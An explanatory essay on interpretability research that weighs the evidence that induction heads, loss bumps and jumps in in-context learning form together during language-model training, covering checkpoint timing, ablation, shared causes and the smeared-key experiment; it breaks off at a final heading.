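# Evidence for claims that training events belong together: induction heads, loss bumps and developmental stages

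## What it means to say that two training events belong together

A co-timing claim is a published claim that two or more changes during a neural network's training happen together and are connected. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the best-known one in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They argued that a small mechanism inside language models, the induction head, forms in the same short stretch of early training in which the models become much better at using context and their error curve shows a bump. They called this stretch the phase change. Other researchers have linked changes in behaviour to grammatical structure inside a model, or to the local learning coefficient, a number that describes the shape of the error surface around a model's current settings.

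Such claims are useful to people who study the insides of trained networks. When a behaviour appears suddenly, whatever else appeared at that moment is a candidate for its mechanism, which narrows the search. But "X forms when Y changes" can express at least four different claims, and good evidence for one may have no bearing on another. Telling them apart requires some definitions.

### Steps, loss, checkpoints and seeds

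A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it gives a probability to each token that could come next. Its predictions depend on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. In each step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text. The training program then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the prediction error, and moves it a little in that direction. The learning rate controls how far the weights move. Many runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its full value.

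The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 nats when *p* is one half and about 4.6 nats when *p* is one in a hundred. The loss curve plots the average over many thousands of tokens against training time. It normally falls fast at first and then more and more slowly. Olsson and colleagues use "bump" to mean a stretch in which the loss falls more steeply than just before and just after, not a rise in the loss. Since the curve is an average, an ability that affects only a few tokens can appear without visibly changing it.

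A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Researchers usually study a run afterwards from its checkpoints, so they can time events only as finely as the checkpoints are spaced. If two curves both jump between the checkpoints at steps 4,000 and 5,000, nobody can tell from those checkpoints which jumped first. The onset of a change is the step at which a measured quantity starts to change rapidly, according to a stated rule, such as the first checkpoint at which a score passes a tenth of its final value. A different rule can give a different onset and even reverse the order of two events.

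The seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and, in some studies, the order of its data, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds has implicitly decided to treat the details peculiar to one seed as noise to average over. This decision matters for claims about timing, because two events that coincide in one run may do so only because of its seed.

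### Layers, attention heads and in-context learning

The models discussed here are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors and adds its results to them. The running sum is called the residual stream, and later layers can read from it what earlier layers added.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. Several heads work in parallel in one layer. For each position *i*, a head computes a query vector q_i and a key vector k_i from the residual stream at that position. The dot product q_i · k_j scores how well an earlier position *j* matches position *i*, and the softmax function turns these scores into shares of attention that add up to one. The head then adds to position *i* a mixture of information from the positions it attended to, weighted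 by their shares. Most transformers also have MLP blocks, which process each position separately.

In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the text already in its input, with no change to its weights. Some authors use the term for a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Olsson and colleagues use it more broadly, to mean that tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near its beginning. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A hypothetical model with a loss of 4.0 at the 50th token and 3.5 at the 500th has a score of −0.5. A more negative score means that the model gains more from context.

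### How an induction head works

Suppose a model must predict the next token after "Nora Quist missed the train because Nora", where each word is one token. A reader who had never seen the surname could still guess "Quist", because it followed "Nora" earlier in the text. Two attention heads in different layers can together carry out the same inference.

The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from every position to the one just before it and writes into the residual stream which token is there. Position 2 then holds its own token, "Quist", and the information that "Nora" came just before it. Position 3 holds "missed" and the information that "Quist" came just before it.

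The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 7 it forms a query from the current token, "Nora". It forms its keys from the information that the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 indicates that the preceding token was "Nora". The query matches this key, and the head attends to position 2. It does not attend to position 1, where "Nora" itself appears, because the key there also reflects the preceding token, and there is none. The head then copies the token at position 2 by raising the model's score for "Quist" as the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the shift of the keys by one token as the central trick. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

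A single head cannot do this in a standard transformer. It scores a position using only what the residual stream holds at that position and at the current one, and position 2 holds no information about "Nora" until an earlier head puts it there. The usual induction head therefore needs at least two layers. Elhage and colleagues note that models that store position information in the residual stream can use a different algorithm, so the definition of an induction head does not require a previous-token head, although one is usually involved.

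Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour. They show the model the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row, and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and makes that token more likely as the next one (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't use learned knowledge of which words go together. The prefix-matching score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the right token on these sequences. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements form a continuum, though a clear group of heads scores far above chance. So a claim that induction heads "form" at some step depends on a score that rises from one checkpoint to the next and on a rule for how high it must be.

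### Four claims in one phrase

Let X be an internal structure and Y a change in loss or behaviour. "X forms when Y happens" can mean any of the following.

- (a) Shared window: the rapid changes in X and Y fall in the same stretch of training.
- (b) Shared cause: some third factor, in the set-up of the run or earlier in training, brings about both.
- (c) Computation: at a given checkpoint, X carries out the computation that produces the behaviour.
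- (d) Formation: the forming of X produced the change in Y.

We can observe whether X and Y changed in the same window, and more closely spaced checkpoints can refute the claim that they did by showing that Y had finished changing before X began. Unrelated changes can also share a window. Within one run, nearly every curve drifts in one direction because the model is getting better at nearly everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) discusses a similar example from the philosopher Elliott Sober: sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they correlate from year to year, but there is no reason to think they are connected. Two sharp bends in one window are harder to dismiss than two slow trends, but how much harder depends on how narrow the window is and how many other curves bend at some point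 in the run.

Changes in the two measures may also coincide partly because of how they are defined. The training loss averages over all token positions and the in-context learning score compares the loss at two of them, so a sudden improvement late in the context changes both, and that part of the coincidence needs no causal explanation.

The encyclopedia's standard example of a shared cause involves a barometer. A fall in air pressure causes both the drop in the barometer's mercury and the storm that follows. A shared cause C screens off the two events, A and B, from each other: p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) · p(B | C), and likewise when C is absent. Once the pressure is known, reading the barometer doesn't improve the forecast. Olsson and colleagues raise a possible shared cause as an alternative to their own main hypothesis. The model may learn, at that point in training, to combine its layers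 through the residual stream, which would enable both induction heads and other mechanisms. The probabilities in the formula refer to many runs, and a single run supplies only one instance of each event. If researchers can move a proposed shared cause to another point in training and X or Y stays where it was, that is evidence against the proposal.

Claim (c) concerns a model at one checkpoint. The standard test is ablation, which removes or replaces the output of one part, usually a head, to see what changes. If the behaviour stays the same, it did not depend on that part at that checkpoint. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish necessity, which ablation tests, from sufficiency, which researchers test by patching. Patching inserts activations recorded on one input into the model's processing of another.

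*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets three conditions for reading an ablation result causally. First, the experimenter has to verify what the operation sets to zero. An attention layer mixes the outputs of its heads, so zeroing one head's output before the mixing removes that head, while zeroing numbers after the mixing removes part of every head. Second, the measure of performance must be continuous and have room to rise or fall. Third, the effect must be larger than that of removing comparable heads, on data that wasn't used to choose the head. Even then, the result supports only an effect of that particular ablation on the prompts tested, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. It doesn't show that the mechanism is located in that head and nowhere else.

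Claim (d) implies that if X had not formed, or had formed later, Y would not have changed as it did when it did. The direct test is a formation intervention, which prevents, delays or hastens X during training. If Y still changes on its old schedule, (d) is wrong for that set-up. Joshi and colleagues point out that a correlation fits a direct effect and a hidden common cause equally well, and that interventions can separate the two. But an intervention strong enough to stop a head from forming may damage training in other ways, so if Y then fails to change, either the missing head or the other damage could be the reason. The obvious control is a comparable intervention on another head.

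Computation and formation are easy to confuse, but a structure can be involved in either without the other. Late in training, a head might take over a behaviour that other parts of the model had produced first. Ablating the head at the final checkpoint would then support (c), but (d) would still be false. Conversely, a structure might set off a change and later become dispensable. Removing a head from a finished model also differs from training without it, because the other weights developed in its presence and a model that never had it might have developed a substitute.

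### An invented run

In a hypothetical run, a small model trains for 20,000 steps, with a warm-up that ends at step 2,000 and a checkpoint every 250 steps. The prefix-matching score of one head climbs from 0.05 to 0.60 between steps 1,750 and 2,500. In the same window, the model's accuracy at closing brackets in code rises from 20% to 85%. The two curves bend at the same time when plotted on one chart, and (a) is true.

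Now the researcher removes the head at step 2,500, and bracket accuracy stays at 85%, so claim (c) fails. She repeats the run from the same seed but prevents the head from ever attending to the right token. The bracket curve still bends at step 2,000, so claim (d) fails too. Then she stretches the warm-up to 4,000 steps, and both curves bend near step 4,000. The full learning rate was the shared cause, and it sped up two kinds of learning that did not depend on each other.

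The two events coincide in the original run and move together when the warm-up is longer. This suggests that they share a cause, but these two runs alone don't prove that the head improves bracket matching. If only one curve had moved, even the shared cause would have been in doubt, and luck would have been the most likely explanation of the original coincidence.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

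| Evidence | Bears on | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finer timing | (a); also (d), which is in trouble if Y changes before X starts to form | Whether a third factor set off both |
| Ablation | (c), at the checkpoint tested | How the behaviour arose during training |
| Architecture change | (a), by showing whether the events still coincide after a shift; (b) and (d) jointly | Which of (b) and (d) explains a joint shift |
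| Formation intervention | (d); also (b), if the intervention affects X alone | Side effects on the rest of training; whether X computes Y at later checkpoints |
| Replication | (a), as a regularity and not an accident of one run | Why the events coincide |

An architecture change is a broad intervention. It alters the model from the first step, and a change that makes X easier to form may make other things easier too. If X and Y both move earlier, that is evidence against pure coincidence, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the result of the longer warm-up in the invented run.

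Replication can provide more evidence than the table suggests if onset times vary enough between seeds. Researchers can then check whether Y changes late in the runs where X forms late. If the timing of Y is unrelated to the timing of X, both (b) and (d) lose support. If the two vary together, a causal link of some kind becomes more likely, but distinguishing a shared cause from an effect of X on Y still requires an intervention.

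## How the induction-head paper measured the coincidence

Olsson and colleagues made six arguments in 2022. The first is about timing and bears on claim (a), the shared window. They offered it as a first step towards the stronger claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compared checkpoints from 34 transformers, each trained once. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half with MLP blocks and half without. Six "full-scale" models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million weights to 40 layers and 13 billion. The others included small models trained only on internet books and small models with an altered attention mechanism.

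### Four curves from two kinds of data

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" computed the in-context learning score by running every checkpoint on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and comparing the average loss at the 500th token with the average loss at the 50th. Before the window, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the later token. After the window, it was about 0.4 nats lower, and the difference stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes, although the one-layer model never gained much. Because the loss is a logarithm, a difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, in a geometric average, compared with about 1.16 times for a difference of 0.15 nats.

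Olsson and colleagues chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, as they acknowledge, so they also examined how the loss falls along the whole text. Before the window, the loss largely stopped improving at around token 50, while after the window it kept improving beyond that point, so the jump is not an artefact of one pair of positions. But the score does not measure what a model learns from the first 50 tokens, and the paper found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten, so two models with the same score of 0.4 can differ a good deal in how well they use context.

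The prefix-matching score measures how much attention a head pays to the tokens that induction would pick out. Each test sequence consists of 25 random tokens repeated four times, and a head's score is its average over ten such sequences. A head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would score about 0.03 or less. In models with at least two layers, some heads' scores rose abruptly to high values in the same window in which the in-context learning score jumped, but no head's score did so in the one-layer model.

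The third measurement is the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues describe the bump as the only place in training where the curve is not convex, meaning that its descent gets steeper instead of flatter, though they note that the six-layer model with MLP blocks also had an unexplained loss spike and that a later change of settings left a slight deviation in the curves of all the small models. The comparison with the one-layer model is more informative, because its curve has no bump and the curves of the deeper small models first diverge from it at the phase change. The loss is an average over many predictions, so a visible bump suggests that many of them changed.

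The fourth measurement used the loss on one random token from each of the 10,000 texts, with the same tokens for every model, so each checkpoint gives a list of 10,000 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these lists differ most, and the first two directions form a two-dimensional map on which each training run traces a path. The map for the twelve small models has 2,400 points. The paths turn sharply in the window, again except for the one-layer model's. A turn provides information that the bump in the loss curve doesn't, because it shows that the model began to improve on different tokens and not just at a different speed.

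The four matching curves are weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be, because three of them overlap. The loss curve overlaps with the in-context learning score, and the map uses the same 10,000 losses as the loss curve. Only the prefix-matching score is computed from attention patterns, and it uses neither losses nor ordinary text. The coincidence to explain is therefore between one change in what the models predict and one change in where their heads attend.

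*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also compares the model's losses on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the differences involved repeated tokens. The model became much better at completing the name "Dursley", which recurs in the passage. It became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the model now predicted it again. An induction head would produce this mistake, whereas a general improvement in prediction would not. The passage is described in the paper as a single anecdote, but it links the two changes by content as well as timing. Any other mechanism that copies from earlier in the text would also fit this evidence.

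### How the authors drew the window

Coloured bands on the charts mark the phase change. According to the captions, Olsson and colleagues chose the interval from the derivative of the in-context learning score, which is one of the curves they were comparing, so that score jumps inside the band by construction. Much the same is true of the loss bump and the turn on the map, since both reflect the same losses. The real test is whether the heads' scores rise inside the band. They do, but Olsson and colleagues don't date the heads' onset separately in Argument 1, so readers have to judge the match by eye. Heads that began to form a few hundred million tokens after the in-context learning score began to climb would still pass this test, although that order would count against claim (d).

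The paper also gives two different ranges for the window. The main text puts it at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, "maybe" 1 to 2 percent of the way through training for large models. The technical details put the phase change of the small models at approximately 1 to 3 billion tokens. The two ranges overlap only between 2.5 and 3 billion. Later work cites both. Barez and colleagues give 2.5 to 5 billion in their 2026 survey. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider cite 1 to 3 billion in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) and contrast it with another study's range of 64 million to 2 billion.

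Olsson and colleagues add that over 75% of the final in-context learning forms inside the window. This figure can't be derived from the rounded scores alone. A model that enters the window just below 0.15 nats and ends at 0.4 gains at least 62.5% of the total there, and a gain of over 75% requires a starting score below 0.1. The figures are consistent because 0.15 is an upper limit. Olsson and colleagues say that one might "naively" attribute that percentage of in-context learning to induction heads.

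The small models would have allowed a stricter comparison. The authors saved 200 checkpoints of each, one every 50 steps (roughly 50 million tokens), so about 40 fall between 1 and 3 billion tokens, enough to date each curve separately and see which moved first. Without separate dates, the many checkpoints help less, because the window covers about 2 billion of the 10 billion tokens in these runs. An unrelated change equally likely to start at any point in training would start inside the window about one time in five.

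Aoyama and colleagues used an explicit rule to date the onset of the rise in prefix-matching scores. They fitted three straight segments to the curve, for the initial stagnation, the rapid rise and the plateau, and took the point where the first two meet. They also measured how often the model correctly completes a repeated sequence of random tokens. In every run, this accuracy improved abruptly after the rise in the heads' scores. Some of the delay comes from the measure, because accuracy counts only the model's top choice. A model that moves the right token from last to second among some 50,000 candidates does not improve its accuracy.

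*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found the same order with a different measure, which tracks how strongly the losses on repeated tokens vary together when the weights are perturbed around a checkpoint. The public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, were too far apart around the time induction heads formed, so the researchers trained a small transformer and saved it more often. The scores of the heads that later became induction heads began to rise just before the measure did. Both results fit the idea that the heads come first, but both concern repeated random tokens, a task very close to the definition of an induction head, so they do not establish the order of events for in-context learning on ordinary text.

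### What a doubling grid can show

The timing evidence is much weaker for the full-scale models. Olsson and colleagues had saved them at steps 2^5, 2^6 and so on up to 2^17, with one or two final saves, which makes 15 checkpoints per model and 14 for the largest. Since 2^11 steps correspond to 2.15 billion tokens, one step processes about 1.05 million. The part of the grid around the phase change looks like this:

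| Step | Tokens seen (billions) | Inside 2.5–5 billion? | Inside 1–3 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^9 = 512 | 0.54 | no | no |
| 2^10 = 1,024 | 1.07 | no | yes |
| 2^11 = 2,048 | 2.15 | no | yes |
| 2^12 = 4,096 | 4.29 | yes | no |
| 2^13 = 8,192 | 8.59 | no | no |

Only one checkpoint lies in the window that the main text gives. The table applies to models of up to 16 layers. In the 24-layer and 40-layer models, the number of tokens per step increases at some point after step 2^11, so their next checkpoint comes after more tokens and may fall outside the window.

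If both the prefix-matching scores and the in-context learning score are low at step 2,048 and high at step 4,096, they could have started rising nearly 2 billion tokens apart, in either order. The grid also makes it hard to tell whether a change was abrupt, because a steady rise over the whole gap would look like a jump from one point to the next.

The 13 regular checkpoints leave 12 gaps. If two unrelated changes are each equally likely to fall in any gap, the probability that both fall in the same one is 1/12, or about 8%. If neighbouring gaps also count as a match, which is tempting on such a coarse grid, the probability rises to 34/144, or about 24%.

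Assuming that all gaps are equally likely is generous to the claim that the two changes belong together. If each change independently falls into gap *i* with probability p_i, they share a gap with probability Σ p_i², which is smallest when all the p_i are equal. The last gap covers half of the training, the one before it a quarter, and so on, so if each change is equally likely at every training step, the chance of a match is about one third.

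One could also estimate the chance of a coincidence from the measured curves themselves. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for several measures of how a model's output weights change. They shifted each curve in time independently, wrapping the end round to the beginning, so that it kept its shape but lost its alignment with the others. They then checked whether the real curves lined up better than the shifted ones. The same test on two curves with 13 checkpoints would have only 13 possible alignments, so even a perfect match could not reach a probability below 1/13, and a single full-scale run can't provide strong evidence against chance.

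Olsson and colleagues argued that two sharp transitions are very unlikely to coincide across so many models without a causal connection. If each full-scale model had a 1/12 probability of matching by luck, and the matches were independent, all six would match with probability (1/12)^6, or about one in three million.

That multiplication wrongly treats the models as independent trials. All models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, and the models within a series also shared much of their training procedure. Suppose this shared setup caused one change at 3.1 billion tokens and an unrelated one at 3.9 billion, regardless of model size. Both changes would fall between steps 2^11 and 2^12, so the two curves would match in every model on the same grid. After the first match, the others would be nearly certain, and the probability of all six matching would stay close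 to 1/12. With checkpoints every 50 million tokens, the two changes would appear about 15 checkpoints apart.

The models did differ in size and in their initial weights, so the truth lies somewhere between one trial and six. Later evidence puts it nearer to one, at least for the timing of the heads. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion weights:

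U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

U is the number of training steps before induction heads emerge, B is the number of texts in a batch and C is the length of each text in tokens. Predicted and observed emergence points, expressed in tokens, correlated at 0.986. Model size had no detectable effect once the formula included B and C. Repeating six of the configurations with two more seeds each barely changed the timing. Models with the same batch size and text length should therefore form induction heads at nearly the same step, so training a larger model on the same schedule adds little evidence about timing. Training models with different batch sizes or text lengths would be more informative, because it would show whether the jump in the in-context learning score moves along with the heads.

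Two comparisons in the original study vary something important, the training data in one and the number of layers in the other. When Olsson and colleagues trained small models on the books dataset, the phase change developed in the same way, so a peculiar stretch of text in the main dataset can't have triggered it. In one-layer models, both the induction heads and the jump in in-context learning are missing. Depth changes much else about a transformer, and Olsson and colleagues call the one-layer result weak evidence. It is still stronger evidence against pure coincidence than another multi-layer model in which both appear together.

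### Warm-up and other shared causes

If the two changes did not coincide by chance, something may have set off both. A change in the training schedule could have done so, but the paper's main text reports that the window does not appear to correspond to a scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay (a setting that pulls the weights towards zero).

In the technical details, however, the authors acknowledge that the phase change overlapped with learning-rate warm-up in the small models. The learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the phase change ran from about 1 to 3 billion, so warm-up continued through the first quarter of the phase change. If the rise was linear, the learning rate was at two thirds of its full value when the phase change began. The authors also report that they reduced weight decay at step 4,750, or about 5 billion tokens. That is well after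 the small models' phase change, but at the edge of the 2.5-to-5-billion-token window in the main text.

The two largest models also had a scheduled increase in tokens per step after step 2^11. This increase began at or after 2.15 billion tokens, perhaps inside the window, and the main text does not mention it among the possible causes. It could matter, because Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of tokens per step affects when induction heads emerge.

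None of this shows that the learning-rate schedule caused the phase change. The one-layer model has no bump, so a rising learning rate is not enough to produce one. The schedule could still determine when deeper models start to learn several things at once. Changing the length of the warm-up and seeing which curves shift would test this directly.

He and colleagues ran a related test on the readout, the matrix that turns a model's final vector into a score for every possible next token. In Pythia, the readout reorganises most strongly between about step 512 and step 1,600 of 143,000. They trained three models of 31 million weights each that differed only in the readout's learning rate, and a higher rate made the readout develop earlier. A learning rate can therefore affect the timing of at least one early change. But they trained each model only once, analysed 16 checkpoints per model, and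 did not test induction heads.

The readout may itself be a shared influence. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 in all seven Pythia models it examined, which is within the period when the readout reorganises. Experiments by He and colleagues also showed that a model's internal vectors can contain information that its readout does not yet express. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a Pythia model at step 1,000 ranked the wrong verb, "is", above "are". Applying the readout from the end of training to the same internal vector reversed the ranking.

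The loss and the in-context learning score depend on the readout, while the prefix-matching score depends only on attention. An improving readout could therefore delay or sharpen changes in the first two without affecting the prefix-matching score. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in the 2022 study's models.

Olsson and colleagues themselves raised a broader explanation, that the model learns at this point to compose its layers. If other mechanisms that improve in-context learning also depend on this ability, induction heads account for only part of the improvement. The one-layer comparison is useful evidence against a simple effect of warm-up, but it can't test this explanation because a one-layer model has no layers to compose. More frequent checkpoints can't settle the question either, since both explanations predict that the changes coincide. Olsson and colleagues consider the possibility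 again for large models, which have more heads available for other mechanisms. The *Harry Potter* passage favours a copying mechanism for the changes it covers, but it is too small a sample to show how much of the whole improvement came from copying.

Later work indicates that some large changes in a model's attention happen outside the window in which induction heads form, which makes a shared cause harder to believe. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction heads and attention sinks in three models with about a billion active weights each. Attention sinks are heads that place much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. In one model, induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, but sinks did not make up half of the heads until 264 billion. In another, the figures were 20 billion and 419 billion. Learning to compose layers might still trigger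 a particular family of mechanisms, but it did not bring about every major change in attention at once.

Xu's checkpoints cannot time the original coincidence more precisely, though. The study sampled its Pythia model at 1.1 billion tokens and next at 6.3 billion, so the whole window from 2.5 to 5 billion falls between two checkpoints. Another of the three models has no public checkpoint before 20 billion tokens.

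### "Medium, Correlational"

Olsson and colleagues graded this evidence "Medium, Correlational" for small attention-only models, small models with MLP blocks and large models. They gave that grade both to the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and to the claim that they contribute the majority of it. However, they wrote that a coincidence among only 15 points in time is less surprising and weaker evidence. This caveat applies to the full-scale models but not the small ones, so a lower grade for the large models would have fitted their caution better. A match in timing also supports some contribution much more directly than a majority share.

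Their last caution is that the mechanisms behind in-context learning may change after the window, even though the in-context learning score stays near 0.4 nats until the end of training. The score is the difference between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling, so the loss at the 500th has to fall by the same amount to keep the score constant. Those later improvements are probably harder to make, and new mechanisms could be responsible for them. They found it mysterious that the two trends should balance so exactly, and concluded that the case for induction heads is more solid at the phase change than at the end of training.

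Later studies support that distinction. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports that few-shot accuracy in Pythia models begins to improve at around the time induction heads appear, then keeps rising gradually. A second group of heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate, appears only at around step 16,000. The set of induction heads also changes during training. Xu identified the heads that met the criterion for induction when the ability first formed and those that met it at the end of training. Only about a third of the combined set met it at both times.

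## The smeared-key experiment, which changed the architecture

Timing alone can't show whether induction heads caused the jump in in-context learning. So in their second argument, Olsson and colleagues changed the models to make induction heads easier to form, and checked whether the jump moved too. The idea came from the single-layer transformer, the only model in which neither the heads nor the jump had appeared.

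### What the one-layer model can show

In a one-layer model, no earlier head can write the preceding token into each position, so the usual induction head cannot form, but the model might still do the task another way. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved how large a one-layer model must be to do it by any method. Their proof uses a sequence that alternates between markers and answers (e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2 and so on up to e_k, f_k) and ends with a question mark. One of the markers is also a question mark, and the correct output is the answer that follows it. A single layer has to weigh each answer without knowing which marker precedes it. The answers' contribution to the output is therefore the same whichever marker is the question mark, so it must contain enough information to recover any of the answers, which takes *k*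 bits if each answer is 0 or 1.

In a one-layer model with *h* heads, vectors of *m* numbers and *p* bits per number, the product *hmp* must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Two layers are enough with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector size, and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length. In later theoretical work, the limit also depends on model size. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states it for one-layer models whose size grows more slowly than the sequence, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) concludes that one layer cannot represent an induction head efficiently.

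The theorem does not clearly exclude a solution in the one-layer models of the 2022 study. With 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and an assumed 16 bits per number, *hmp* is about 147,000, while the test texts were 512 tokens long. The better evidence is that the models did not learn one in training, since they formed no induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues call the comparison with one-layer models weak evidence because depth changes so much else. In their small models, a second layer adds 12 heads, many more weights and every mechanism in which one head uses another's output. They also cite earlier research in which one-layer transformers did not follow the scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training. They suggest the lack of induction heads may be why, but the finding could also mean that one-layer models are unusual in several respects.

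The comparison is more useful for ruling out simple copying, where a head copies the tokens it attends to without matching what came before. One-layer models also have heads that do this, yet they never show the large improvement, so simple copying can't explain it.

### Putting the previous token into the key

The "smeared key" architecture gives a head the missing information directly, without a second layer. It replaces each key with a mixture of the key at that position and the key at the position before:

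k_j = σ(α)k_j + (1−σ(α))k_(j−1)

The keys on the right are the ordinary ones. The function σ turns any number α into a share between 0 and 1. Each head has its own α, which training adjusts along with the weights, so a one-layer model with 12 heads gains just 12 parameters. The first token in a text has no predecessor and keeps its ordinary key.

In the sequence X, A, B, A, an induction head at position 4 should attend to position 3, because B followed the earlier A. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the ordinary keys for X, A and B are perpendicular unit vectors *x*, *a* and *b*, and the query at position 4 is 8*a*. Suppose also that the head has learned σ(α) = 0.1, so each key comes mostly from the previous token.

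| Position | Token | Ordinary key | Score | Attention | Smeared key | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | x | 0 | under 0.1% | x | 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | A | a | 8 | 50% | 0.1a + 0.9x | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| 3 | B | b | 0 | under 0.1% | 0.1b + 0.9a | 7.2 | 99.6% |
| 4 | A | a | 8 | 50% | 0.1a + 0.9b | 0.8 | 0.2% |

With ordinary keys, the head attends to the two copies of A and not to B. With smeared keys, it attends almost entirely to B. The formula changes only the keys, so the information the head copies from position 3 is still about B alone. The head can therefore raise B's score as the next token using one layer instead of two.

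The architecture allows this behaviour but does not force it. At σ(α) = 0.5, positions 2, 3 and 4 would each score 4 and get about a third of the attention. At σ(α) = 1, the head is ordinary. Training still has to find a low value for α in some head, a query that matches the right keys, and an output that copies.

The mixture is a fair substitute for what a previous-token head does in small models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested two-layer attention-only transformers and reported the results in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. When his group replaced the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the preceding token, they recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the head had caused. But the models' induction heads also matched longer patterns, in which two tokens in a row have to recur. A one-layer model with smeared keys can't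 match these in the same way, because its query still contains only the current token, so it can form only the simplest kind of induction head.

### Two predictions and the result

Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper ones might go through it earlier than usual. If induction heads are one of several major factors, part of the improvement should come early, with the heads, and the rest at the time of the original phase change. This second prediction can be tested only in the deeper models, since a standard one-layer model has no phase change.

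Each model with smeared keys had a control, a standard model of the same size trained in exactly the same way. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, but its control did not. The two-layer model went through it earlier than its control. The paper reports that the improvement in in-context learning moved earlier and mentions no second improvement at the old time, so the outcome matches the first prediction. It shows the shift in charts but does not quantify it.

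Olsson and colleagues write in the main text that in-context learning forms earlier "for two-layer and larger models", but according to their technical details they present the architecture only at one and two layers, so the published evidence on timing comes only from two-layer models. They also trained each model only once. That matters little for the one-layer result, because a different seed is unlikely to produce a phase change where there was none. It could matter more for the two-layer result, which is a difference of degree, although Aoyama and colleagues later found that the timing of induction heads barely changes between seeds in standard models.

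### What the joint shift rules out

The induction heads and the jump in in-context learning moved together at one model depth and appeared together at the other. This is much stronger evidence against coincidence than matching curves from another standard model would be.

The experiment also weakens the case for some of the shared causes that the timing evidence didn't rule out. The models with smeared keys saw the same text in the same order as their controls, under the same learning-rate schedule. If the warm-up or a particular stretch of text alone had determined when the phase change happened, the two-layer model and its control would have gone through it at the same time. The warm-up may still affect the timing, for instance by slowing all learning at first, but it can't be the only factor.

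A one-layer model with smeared keys goes through the phase change even though it has no layers to compose, so learning to compose layers is not necessary for a change of this kind. It is still a possible shared cause in a standard model, which leaves open the broader alternative that the phase change there is the point at which the model learns to compose its layers.

### Why the joint shift does not isolate induction heads

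A smeared key gives every head access to the previous token, which heads can use for more than induction. Suppose the current token is "said" and the text has mentioned a Mr Dursley. A head could learn to respond to "said" by finding positions just after "Mr" and raising the score of the surname there. This would improve in-context learning, and a single layer could do it only with the smeared key. But the head would not be an induction head, because it does not look for an earlier "said", and its prefix-matching score could stay low. If such heads formed at the same time as induction heads, induction heads would appear to cause the whole jump in the in-context learning score.

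The example is hypothetical, but it shows that the second prediction is incomplete. The improvement should split in two only if the other mechanisms gain nothing from the smeared key. Any mechanism that does gain from it would also move earlier, and the result would look like a single early jump. So the two-layer result is evidence against a large contribution from mechanisms that don't use the previous token, but it provides little evidence about those that do.

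The experiment therefore supports some causal link, but it leaves open whether that link is (b), a shared cause, or (d), an effect of the heads' formation on in-context learning. The experimenters introduced the smeared key and both events followed, so the key is itself a shared cause.

A control that mixed the key at each position with the key from two positions back could have helped to separate the two explanations. Heads would get a similar amount of extra information, but a single layer still could not perform ordinary induction, because a head that matched the current token would attend one place too late and copy the wrong token. If in-context learning jumped early in that model too, access to nearby tokens would be the more likely reason. The published controls were standard models, which show the effect of adding smeared keys but not which use of them mattered.

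### A later variant

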